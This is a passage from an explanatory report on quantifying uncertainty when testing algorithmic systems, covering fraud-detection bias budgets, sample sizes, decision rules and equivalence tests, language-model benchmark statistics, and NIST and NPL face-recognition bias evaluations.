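The budget also shows where more work would help. Perfect labels would reduce the expanded uncertainty only from 3.7 to 3.5 points, while testing 2,000 honest claims from people born abroad instead of 500 would reduce it to 2.6. If the gap stayed at 3.0 points, the interval would with that larger sample run from 0.4 to 5.6.

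Testing more claims cannot reduce the last three sources, though. Labels, group labels and repeat runs together contribute 0.78 points, so even an unlimited sample would leave an expanded uncertainty of about 1.6 points. A laboratory that reports ± 0.2 from a million claims has probably left these sources out.

### When errors are rare

The bell-curve approximation in step 4 is unreliable when there are few errors. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials on numerical methods, cautions that the usual rule of thumb for a large enough sample depends heavily on the statistic. If a system makes 2 errors in 500 cases, the simple formula gives 0.4% ± 0.6%, an interval that includes negative error rates.

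An exact interval avoids this by calculating directly from the probability of each error count. Its upper end is the error rate at which 2 or fewer errors in 500 would happen 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 2 or more would happen 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. It extends further above the observed rate of 0.4% than below it because the true rate can't be less than zero.

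When a test finds no errors, the simple formula wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 500 cases with no errors, the upper limit is about 0.6%.

Checking a claim of a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. A laboratory needs about three million independent comparisons without a single false match to show that a system wrongly matches fewer than one pair of people in a million. Finding no errors in a small group is also weak evidence. If a test of 40 people finds no errors, the true error rate for that group could still be about 7%.

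### How many cases does a test need?

The tester should work out the sample size before the test, from the smallest gap worth finding. The usual formula for comparing two rates, with *n* cases from each group, is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 gives a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. If the false positive rate is 6% in one group, the test needs the following numbers of honest claims from each group.

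| Rate in the other group | All from different people | With a variance factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9,500 | 14,300 |
| 8% | 2,600 | 3,800 |
| 9% | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 11% | 480 | 730 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the work. The table covers only sampling uncertainty. The fraud test has 0.78 points of uncertainty from other sources, so no number of claims would reliably reveal a one-point gap, and for that test the money in the first row would be better spent on the labels.

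The laboratory's test was too small by this standard. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, given its combined uncertainty of 1.87 points. Finding no significant gap in such a test is poor evidence of fairness, and a supplier who wanted that result could get it by keeping the sample small.

True positive rates are even harder to compare when positives are rare. To detect a difference between catching 80% of frauds in one group and 75% in the other, the laboratory needs about 1,090 frauds from each. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, it must investigate almost 22,000 claims per group.

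### Uncertainty about a single answer

The budget above is for an error rate over many cases. A doctor or caseworker may instead want to know how far to trust the system's answer about a particular person. Bilson and colleagues proposed a framework for this question at NPL in 2025.

An uncertainty budget for a prediction can list five sources of uncertainty. The training data may contain errors. The inputs may not be enough to determine the answer, since two claims can look identical when only one is fraudulent. The developers chose one type of model out of many. Training may not have found the best settings for that model. The measurements of the new case may also contain errors.

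Bilson and colleagues also compare seven ways of reducing a system's class probabilities, such as 75% fraudulent and 25% honest, to one number between 0 (certain) and 1 (completely uncertain). For that split, the seven methods give values from 0.33 to 0.81. Bilson and colleagues therefore prefer to pass on the full set of probabilities when another calculation will use them. In a project that included NPL and PTB, Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) take up the same task for pulse signals in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*.

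These five sources don't belong in the budget for an error rate. The tester is examining one fixed version, and the test already counts the wrong answers caused by problems in its training. A black-box tester also could not separate most of these sources. But if the system displays a probability with each answer, the tester can check whether those probabilities are calibrated.

### Guidance for testing language models

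Developers of language models usually report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and often give no uncertainty. *HiBayES* (2025), a paper on the statistics of AI evaluation, points out that a figure such as 82% overall accuracy doesn't alone show whether a model has reached a required threshold or is merely within the margin of error. If the requirement is 80%, a score of 82% on 200 independent questions (± 5.4 points) doesn't show whether the model meets it. The same score on 2,000 independent questions (± 1.7 points) would be just enough to show that it does.

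*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes two quantities that such a score could stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy have different uncertainties. If a model always gets the same 800 of 1,000 questions right and the other 200 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same score. Its generalised accuracy has a standard uncertainty of 1.3 points, because another 1,000 questions might have been easier or harder. Running the same questions again would not reduce this uncertainty. If a second model has an 80% chance of getting each question right on each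 attempt, one run leaves a standard uncertainty of 1.3 points in both quantities, and averaging ten runs cuts it to 0.4.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were relatively consistent when a question was repeated, but did much better on some questions than on others. On judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore use more questions for the first kind of task, while repeat runs are more useful for the second.

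Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that estimates both how difficult each question is and how capable each model is. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave similar accuracy figures to simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. However, it requires more assumptions, which the tester has to check and disclose. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a supplier who wanted to claim a lead would have a reason to quote benchmark accuracy.

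A sign-off test nearly always needs generalised accuracy, because the agency will use the program on claims that nobody has seen yet. Generalised accuracy makes sense when the test claims are drawn at random from the agency's files. If a benchmark's questions were written or picked by hand, it is much less clear what population they represent, and so what population the interval applies to.

NIST also drafted AI 800-2, a broader guide to automated benchmark tests intended partly for third-party evaluators, and took public comments until the end of March 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against extending results beyond their intended scope. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers the same kind of test and notes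 that another language model often grades the answers. That model is then the reference standard, so its errors need their own line in the budget, as the investigators' errors did.

### The missing line

The fraud budget has no entry for the difference between the test and real use. The agency will run the program next year, on new claimants, perhaps after fraudsters have learned what it looks for. JCGM warns testers against omitting any meaningful source of uncertainty, because this can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product conforms.

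Changes in the data between testing and use can add more uncertainty than all the other sources together. Bilson and colleagues trained a model on satellite images of part of Scotland from June 2020 to classify each pixel as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement. It misclassified 1.2% of other pixels from the same images and 5.7% of pixels from images taken a year later. The first test used about 170,000 pixels, so its standard uncertainty from sampling would be 0.03 percentage points if the pixels were independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the proper figure is higher, but testing more pixels from 2020 would not have revealed the higher error rate in 2021.

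Even the 5.7% may make the model look better than it is. The labels came from earlier land-cover maps, and the researchers kept only pixels whose class had been stable for three years and which an earlier classifier had labelled with more than 95% confidence. Those pixels made up 4.7% of the area and were presumably easier to classify than the rest.

The objection is that nobody can give a defensible figure for such a mismatch before it happens. If the laboratory enters 0.5 points, the supplier can ask why it isn't 0.2, and a claimants' group can ask why it isn't 3. A made-up entry would then determine the width of the interval while appearing as well supported as the rest of the table.

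The laboratory can instead define the measurand more narrowly, as the gap among this agency's claims in a stated period. The mismatch is then no longer part of the uncertainty, because the result does not cover next year. The GUM allows this, and it is probably the right choice for the laboratory. But the agency still has to decide whether to use the program next year, so it must now judge the effect of the mismatch itself. The report should at least state the population and dates next to the result, where the agency will see them.

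Another reply is that the GUM allows informed judgement, and that assuming zero mismatch is also a judgement, usually a worse one. The laboratory can avoid defending a single figure by showing the effect of several. A mismatch of 1 point would widen the fraud test's interval from ± 3.7 to ± 4.2, and a mismatch of 3 points would widen it to ± 7.1. If the agency's decision is the same across that range, the laboratory doesn't need to settle on one figure. If the decision changes, the agency knows that it depends on the mismatch assumed.

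The laboratory can also measure some of the mismatch. If it knows that next year's claimants will be older, it can give older claimants in the sample more weight. It can test the program at several offices, or on claims from several years, and treat the spread in results as a Type A estimate. Such spreads can be substantial. The AUC of one sepsis model, for example, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. But a standard deviation from four sites is uncertain by about 40%, and it reflects only the ways in which those sites happened to differ.

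## When does an uncertain result count as a pass?

The laboratory measured a gap of 3.0 percentage points between the fraud program's false positive rates for the two groups. The standard uncertainty of that gap, calculated in the laboratory's uncertainty budget, is 1.87 points. The agency's tolerance is 5 points. Whether the program passes depends on the decision rule, which specifies how to account for the uncertainty in the verdict.

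Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that issues a verdict must agree on the decision rule with its customer, unless the requirement already includes one, and must state in its report which rule it applied. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, then the global association of accreditation bodies, adds that the parties should agree on the rule before measurement begins.

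### Simple acceptance and guard bands

The main international guide to decision rules is JCGM 106, a companion to the GUM. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a reprint by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, contains the full text. It begins with the probability that the true value meets the requirement. For a measured value *y* with standard uncertainty *u* and an upper limit *T*, this is

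P = Φ((*T* − *y*)/*u*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. The formula assumes that the tester knew little about the value beforehand. For the fraud program it gives Φ(2.0/1.87), or 86%. (A gap of more than five points in the other direction would also break the requirement, but the chance of that is negligible here.)

Under simple acceptance, a system passes if the measured value is within the tolerance. The program therefore passes, although there is a 14% chance that its true gap is too large. If the laboratory had measured exactly 5.0, the program would still have passed, and that chance would have been 50%.

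To reduce this risk, the parties can make the limit for the measured value stricter than the tolerance by a margin called a guard band. To keep the risk at 5% or less, the guard band must be 1.645 times the standard uncertainty, which makes it 3.1 points here. The program would then fail because its measured gap is above the new limit of 1.9 points.

A guard band can also lie outside the tolerance, so a system fails only on clear evidence. JCGM 106 gives the example of a speeding ticket. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more.

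| Rule | Largest measured gap that passes | Verdict on 3.0 | Chance of passing if the true gap is 6 | Chance of failing if the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 5.0 | Pass | 30% | 2% |
| Guarded acceptance | 1.9 | Fail | 1% | 37% |
| Guarded rejection | 8.1 | Pass | 87% | Under 0.1% |

JCGM 106 calls the risk of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of failing a good one the producer's risk. If the uncertainty is fixed, changing the decision rule to lower one risk raises the other. ILAC assigns the risk of a wrong verdict to the recipient of the verdict, because the recipient chose the rule. This is reasonable for a factory buying steel bolts, but in the fraud test the agency receives the verdict, and the people wrongly flagged had no part in choosing the rule.

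Simple acceptance also sets no limit on measurement uncertainty, so an item can pass even when it probably does not conform. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, gives an example with a tolerance of ±1 and a measured value of 0.5. The item almost certainly conforms if the standard uncertainty is 0.1, but has only an 8% chance of conforming if the uncertainty is 10. It passes in both cases. UKAS therefore regards simple acceptance as invalid under ISO/IEC 17025 unless the parties also agree a maximum uncertainty.

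For measuring instruments, a common limit on the expanded uncertainty is a third of the permitted error. With a tolerance of five points, that limit would be 1.7 points, but the laboratory's uncertainty is 3.7. To reach the limit, the laboratory would need about 25,000 honest claims from each group, because wrong labels and its other non-sampling errors already contribute 1.6 points.

### Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence

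Many bias tests check only whether the data show any difference between the groups. NPL's criterion for calling police face recognition "equitable" is of this type. The fraud program's gap is 1.6 times its standard uncertainty, below the usual threshold of 1.96 times for statistical significance. The laboratory could therefore truthfully report "no significant difference", and the supplier could present this as a pass.

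A small sample makes such a finding easy to get. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerance. The table compares the two tests. It counts only sampling uncertainty and assumes a false positive rate of 6% in the first group.

| Honest claims per group | True gap 8: no significant difference | True gap 8: passes equivalence | True gap 1: no significant difference | True gap 1: passes equivalence |
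|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 85% | 98% |
| 20,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% | Over 99.9% |

A program with an unacceptable gap has an even chance of passing the difference test when the sample has 100 claims per group, while a program with a tolerable gap nearly always fails when it has 20,000. A supplier therefore has reason to keep the sample small under a difference test, but to pay for a large one under an equivalence test.

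The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One checks that the gap is not above +5 points and the other that it is not below −5. The system passes if the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard uncertainties lies entirely between those limits. For the fraud program, that interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1, so the program fails. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3.1-point guard band.

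Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis, the assumption held until the evidence overturns it, to a legal presumption. In a difference test, the presumption is that the system is fair and the critic must prove otherwise, whereas in an equivalence test the gap is presumed too large until the supplier proves it isn't. The first suits a court deciding whether to punish a supplier, but the second fits sign-off better because the supplier is asking for permission to use the system on people.

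The price is a larger sample when the true gap is close to the tolerance *δ*. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of cases needed from each group is roughly

*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*δ* − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|)².

With a tolerance of five percentage points and a false positive rate of 6% in the first group, the laboratory would need about 890 honest claims per group if the second group's rate is 8%, about 2,100 if it is 9% and about 9,000 if it is 10%. These figures account only for sampling error and assume that each claim comes from a different person. Including repeat claimants and the other errors in the fraud test's error budget raises the 2,100 to more than 50,000.

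A supplier may reasonably object that some groups are too small to supply enough cases, so even a perfectly fair system would fail. The laboratory can report the result as inconclusive instead of as evidence of bias, and the agency can then collect cases over several years or allow limited use while testing continues. Calling the system fair because the group is small would leave that group to bear all the risk of undetected bias.

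### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which US employers have long used, does not account for uncertainty in its basic form. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of "adverse impact" in a hiring procedure. The rule began with a California panel on employment testing in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer can still defend a procedure with a low ratio by showing that the procedure is related to the job.

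The ratio is very unstable in small groups. Suppose a program invites 10% of applicants from every group on average, and one group has only 20 applicants. Two invitations to that group would give a ratio of 1.0, and one would give 0.5. This fair program would fail 39% of the time by chance. If it invited 6% of the small group on average, a true ratio of 0.6, it would still pass 34% of the time.

A tester can give the ratio an interval by working with its natural logarithm, which has a standard uncertainty of about

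√((1 − *s*₁)/(*n*₁*s*₁) + (1 − *s*₂)/(*n*₂*s*₂)),

where *s* is each group's selection rate and *n* its size. If a program invites 45 of 100 applicants from one group and 36 of 100 from another, the ratio is exactly 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 1.12. The Uniform Guidelines do make some allowance for chance. They let agencies discount a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and act on a higher one if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

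The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. The revised fraud program leaves unflagged 94% of honest claimants born in the country and 91% of those born abroad, a comfortable ratio of 0.97. If the tester counts wrong flags instead, the rates are 6% and 9%, a ratio of only 0.67.

The rule's legal future is uncertain. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review reports that the opinion would also require plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused a disparity.

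The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected that the action would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, and the EEOC expected no change in how other agencies apply the guidelines. If the guidelines are withdrawn, testers can still calculate the impact ratio, but buyers will need another reason for choosing the 0.8 threshold.

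### Testing many groups

A tester who compares 20 groups with a reference group, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent and no real gaps exist. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A gap must then be about 3.0 times its standard uncertainty, instead of 1.96 times, to count as significant.

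The correction protects the supplier from false accusations, but it also hides real gaps. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a certain gap before the correction has only a 41% chance afterwards, and restoring the 80% takes nearly twice as many cases. If the laboratory doesn't collect them, a correction made for the supplier's benefit leaves people in the affected group more exposed to undetected gaps. A supplier could even gain by asking for more subgroups, since each one raises the threshold for all the others. Vohra and Ravikiran's finding that none of 36 comparisons stayed significant after correction is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds.

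One compromise is to screen all the groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, then retest any flagged group on fresh cases. A false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring, while a large real gap will usually show up again.

When a system must pass an equivalence test for every group, even one unacceptable gap limits its chance of passing to at most 5%, and no correction for the number of groups is needed. The risk shifts to the supplier, because a fair system can fail by chance on any one group. If it has an 80% chance of passing for each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of passing for all of them. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about two and a half times as many cases per group.

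### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A laboratory with an inconclusive result may want to test more cases. The standard ISO 10576 allows a second stage of testing, according to iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods*. But the laboratory can't keep repeating a test until the system passes. A system whose gap is exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing each equivalence test, and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

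Sequential tests deal with this by setting rules in advance for checking the evidence as it accumulates. In June 2026, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, proposed such a test for fairness audits. The tester submits cases in random order and calculates after each one

Λ = log(*L*₁/*L*₀).

*L*₁ is the highest probability of the observed answers under any pair of group rates that differ by more than the tolerance, and *L*₀ is the highest under any pair that differ by no more than the tolerance. The audit fails the system when Λ reaches 2.77, which means *L*₁ is 16 times *L*₀. It passes the system when Λ falls to −1.56, which means *L*₀ is about 4.75 times *L*₁. Otherwise, the audit continues until it runs out of cases or uses up its query budget.

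Suppose an auditor tests 100 cases from each group, and the system says "yes" to 40 people in one group and 20 in the other. The audit tolerates a gap of five points. The true rates that best fit these answers are 40% and 20%, which exceed the tolerance, while the best fit within the tolerance is about 32% and 27%. The answers are about 15 times as likely under the first pair of rates as under the second, so the auditor needs a little more evidence before failing the system.

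Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained neural networks on two US census datasets, ACS and Adult, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They audited the gaps between men and women 20 times in each setting, with a tolerance of five points and at most 4,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for one type of network. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into scores. "Inc." marks settings where the audit was typically inconclusive.

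| Data and quantity | True gap (points) | Yes/no answers | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (inc.) |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 (inc.) | 2,757 (inc.) | 2,512 (inc.) |

Auditing scores instead of decisions halved the number of queries in the easiest case, but reduced it by only 8% for demographic parity when the gap was closer to the tolerance. It also changes what the audit measures. Score audits compare the groups' average scores, with a separate tolerance, and two groups can have the same average but very different decisions. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half the other group scores 10 and half scores 90, both averages are 50. With a threshold of 60, nobody in the first group gets a "yes", but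 half of the second group does. A sign-off test of decisions should therefore use the decisions, even when scores would require fewer queries.

The yes/no audit saved the most queries over a fixed sample when the answer was obvious. For the 17.2-point gap, the audit averaged 191 queries and the fixed sample used 4,000, and both were right in all 20 runs. For the 9.2-point gap, the audit was right in 75% of runs and reached no verdict in the rest, while the fixed sample was always right. For the 7.5-point gap, the audit was right in only 20% of runs and the fixed sample in 100%, but this comparison is unfair to the audit because the fixed sample contained every available case and so reproduced the answer that counted as true.

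None of the yes/no audits reported in detail passed a system whose gap was too large. But Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact guarantees on the error rates, and a pass requires less evidence than a fail because the stopping limits are based on a 5% target for wrongly failing a system and a 20% target for wrongly passing one. A tester who wants to protect the people affected could swap the targets, which would set the limits at 1.56 for a fail and −2.77 for a pass, and check the real error rates by simulation before the audit.

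### Who chooses the tolerance?

JCGM 106 treats tolerances and acceptance limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of getting them wrong. The laboratory can calculate those risks, but its expertise in measurement gives it no special authority to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If legislation prescribes a decision rule, ILAC requires laboratories to follow it. Otherwise, the buyer usually chooses the rule. In the fraud test, the buyer is the agency. Because the agency saves money if the program goes into use, it should consult claimants' representatives and publish the reasons for its choice before the test.

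Those reasons should start with the effect on people. If people born abroad make 10,000 honest claims a year, a gap of five percentage points means 500 more wrong flags than at the other group's rate. Whether that is tolerable may depend on whether a flag leads to a quick check or stops payments for months. If the other group's rate is 6%, a five-point limit also allows a rate of 11%, nearly twice as high, so the agency might want a limit on the ratio as well.

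Current practice is another reasonable basis for setting the tolerance. If the agency's caseworkers already produce a gap of eight points, a program with a gap of four would be an improvement, but if their gap is one point, the same program would make matters worse. The agency also needs to know how small a gap the test can resolve. Because the laboratory's error budget includes errors that a larger sample cannot reduce, even a measured gap of zero could not pass an equivalence test with a tolerance below about 1.3 points. If the agency wants a smaller tolerance, improving the test first is better than accepting a larger gap because of this limit.

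The agency should also set a tolerance for every measure it cares about, because suppliers may build their systems to meet only those in the requirement. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one of their models to satisfy demographic parity. On the Adult data, its demographic parity gap was 0.4 points, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 32 points.

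## What have independent tests of face recognition found?

Since at least 2002, independent tests have found that face recognition works better for some groups than for others. A US test that year found lower accuracy for women than for men, according to *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023). The size of the difference depends heavily on the product, the threshold and the conditions of use.

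Police mostly use the software for searches, in which it compares one face with every photograph in a database. Suppose it wrongly matches a share *f* of pairs of different people. If the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who is not among the *N* photographs returns a wrong person with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ,

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. A false match rate of one in a million therefore gives a false positive in 0.2% of searches of 2,000 photographs, but in about 16% of searches of 180,000.

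### NIST's standing test

Any developer can enter NIST's secret-photograph test at any time, and NIST publishes the results under the product's name.

NIST's best-known report on group differences, from December 2019, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not, which suggests that the faces used in training affect these rates. The software tested is now seven years old. In a later report, NIST also found larger differences in false positives than in false negatives, and cautioned that few generalisations hold for every algorithm.

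Suppliers quote NIST's results to buyers, and these second-hand figures can mislead. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), prepared for Essex Police, gives false match rates that the force attributes to a 2022 NIST test of software from its supplier, Corsight. The rates are 1.1 per 1,000 for Black women, 1.0 for white men, 0.7 for Black men and 0.5 for white women. The assessment describes the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 0.6 per 1,000, as the smallest "bias differential" of any algorithm submitted. But the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women.

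The threshold behind these figures would also be far too lenient for a street camera. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and a list of 2,000 wanted people, about 86% of innocent passers-by would set off an alert. The figures themselves are in doubt, because Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited or Corsight's claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm. Buyers should take such figures from NIST's own publications.

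### The National Physical Laboratory's 401 faces

British police use face recognition in three ways. In live recognition, a camera scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. In retrospective recognition, officers search a database for a face from an existing image, such as a frame of security footage. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches for a match. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested NEC's NeoFace software for all three uses on behalf of London's Metropolitan Police, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023).

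For that test, NPL's team collected a set of faces in 2022 and has reused it since. The set contains 401 people aged 12 to 76, who were recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets and described their own ethnicity and gender. They include 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men. To make the searches realistic, NPL added about 180,000 police custody photographs of some 116,000 other people, with about 30,000 photographs from each of the same six groups.

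A balanced database makes it easier to compare groups, because false matches are usually between people of the same ethnicity and gender. In a database with few Black women, a search for a Black woman would have fewer chances to produce a false match. NPL's false positive rates therefore apply to a balanced database, and the rates in a real police database will differ.

The widely quoted rule that live recognition treats groups equitably at a threshold of 0.6 or above comes from the NEC results NPL published in 2023. Essex Police repeated the figure in an assessment of its own system, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* notes, but that system runs Corsight's software. Each product has its own scoring scale, so a safe threshold for one can't be assumed safe for another.

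### The software behind the Police National Database

In October 2025, the National Physical Laboratory reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* on Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that UK police forces use to search the Police National Database. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database.

But with no threshold, a search also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and every one of them is wrong. NPL therefore ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software returned someone with a score above each threshold.

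| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people (0.04%), but that ratio is very uncertain because the 0.04% probably comes from a single false positive. At 0.7, the ratio was only about four, but the difference was 39 percentage points, up from 5 at 0.8. Black women accounted for most of the gap at 0.8, where the rate for Black men was 0.4%, lower than the 5.3% for Asian men.

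The figure of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. It is based on some 590 searches, using about ten photographs of each of sixty women. Treating those searches as independent would have given a standard error of only 1.2 points. The actual standard error is larger because the software made repeated errors on some women and none on others.

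Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but opened another gap. At that setting the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, and these differences were statistically significant. It found only 83% of Black men.

NPL points out that a false positive in a retrospective search directly affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the image. NPL therefore estimated who would be wrongly named as the top candidate if the people searched for had a similar demographic mix to the people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests NPL used, but 4% of the wrong top candidates with no threshold and 9% at a threshold of 0.7. NPL concludes that the choice of people to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but at the 0.7 threshold Black women's share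 of the errors was still about nine times their share of the searches. Part of that gap comes from the balanced database, which holds far more Black women than a police photograph database normally would.

In December 2025, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

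The complaint is understandable, since a force that gets fewer candidates will miss some offenders. However, the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing candidates were the wrong people. NPL's test suggests that a high threshold loses few correct matches when the photographs are good. But its test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and images from security cameras usually score lower even when the match is right. To base their threshold on evidence, the police would need a test with the kind of images they search.

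### The same faces, no errors

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran the same 3,513 searches on software from Idemia, which the Home Office had chosen for a new national matching service. According to NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software found every person who was in the database and returned no one when the person was not, at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale.

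NPL found differences between groups only at thresholds well outside that range. At a threshold lenient enough to give false positives in 5% of searches, false positive rates differed significantly only by age. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of the people it should find, the software found 97% of Asian people, 95% of white people and 93% of Black people.

The faces and database were the same, so Cognitec's higher error rate for Black women must come from its software. A buyer could have avoided most of the problem by buying a different product, at least for images as good as these.

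### Corsight's software on recorded video

Live recognition is harder because people walk past at an angle, in sunlight or shade, and often behind someone else. For the 2022 tests, NPL's volunteers mingled with the public at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times. NPL kept the video, so it can run the same footage through any later product.

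The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the results for the software Essex Police use. NPL searched all 180,000 photographs, far more than any police watchlist has contained so far, to produce enough errors to study.

| Threshold | Watchlist subjects found | False alerts | People with a false alert | False alert rate, all | False alert rate, Black women |
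|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 1.20% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 0.52% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.17% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.33% |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rate of false alerts is proportional to the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 55, NPL expects a watchlist of 18,000 to produce one false alert per 5,700 people, and a watchlist of 1,800 to produce one per 57,000. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000.

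At a setting of 55, NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups in how often the software found people or gave false alerts, and judged the software equitable. At a setting of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, it judged the software not equitable.

### When is a difference "equitable"?

NPL considers a system equitable if the groups show no difference, the difference is not statistically significant, or the difference is inconsequential for the people affected. By accepting a non-significant difference, NPL uses a difference test instead of an equivalence test, so a system can pass simply because the sample is small.

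At a threshold of 55, only three of the 401 people set off false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman set off five of the seven alerts, on half of her ten walks. NPL notes that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference between groups, yet under its criterion this lack of evidence counts as a pass.

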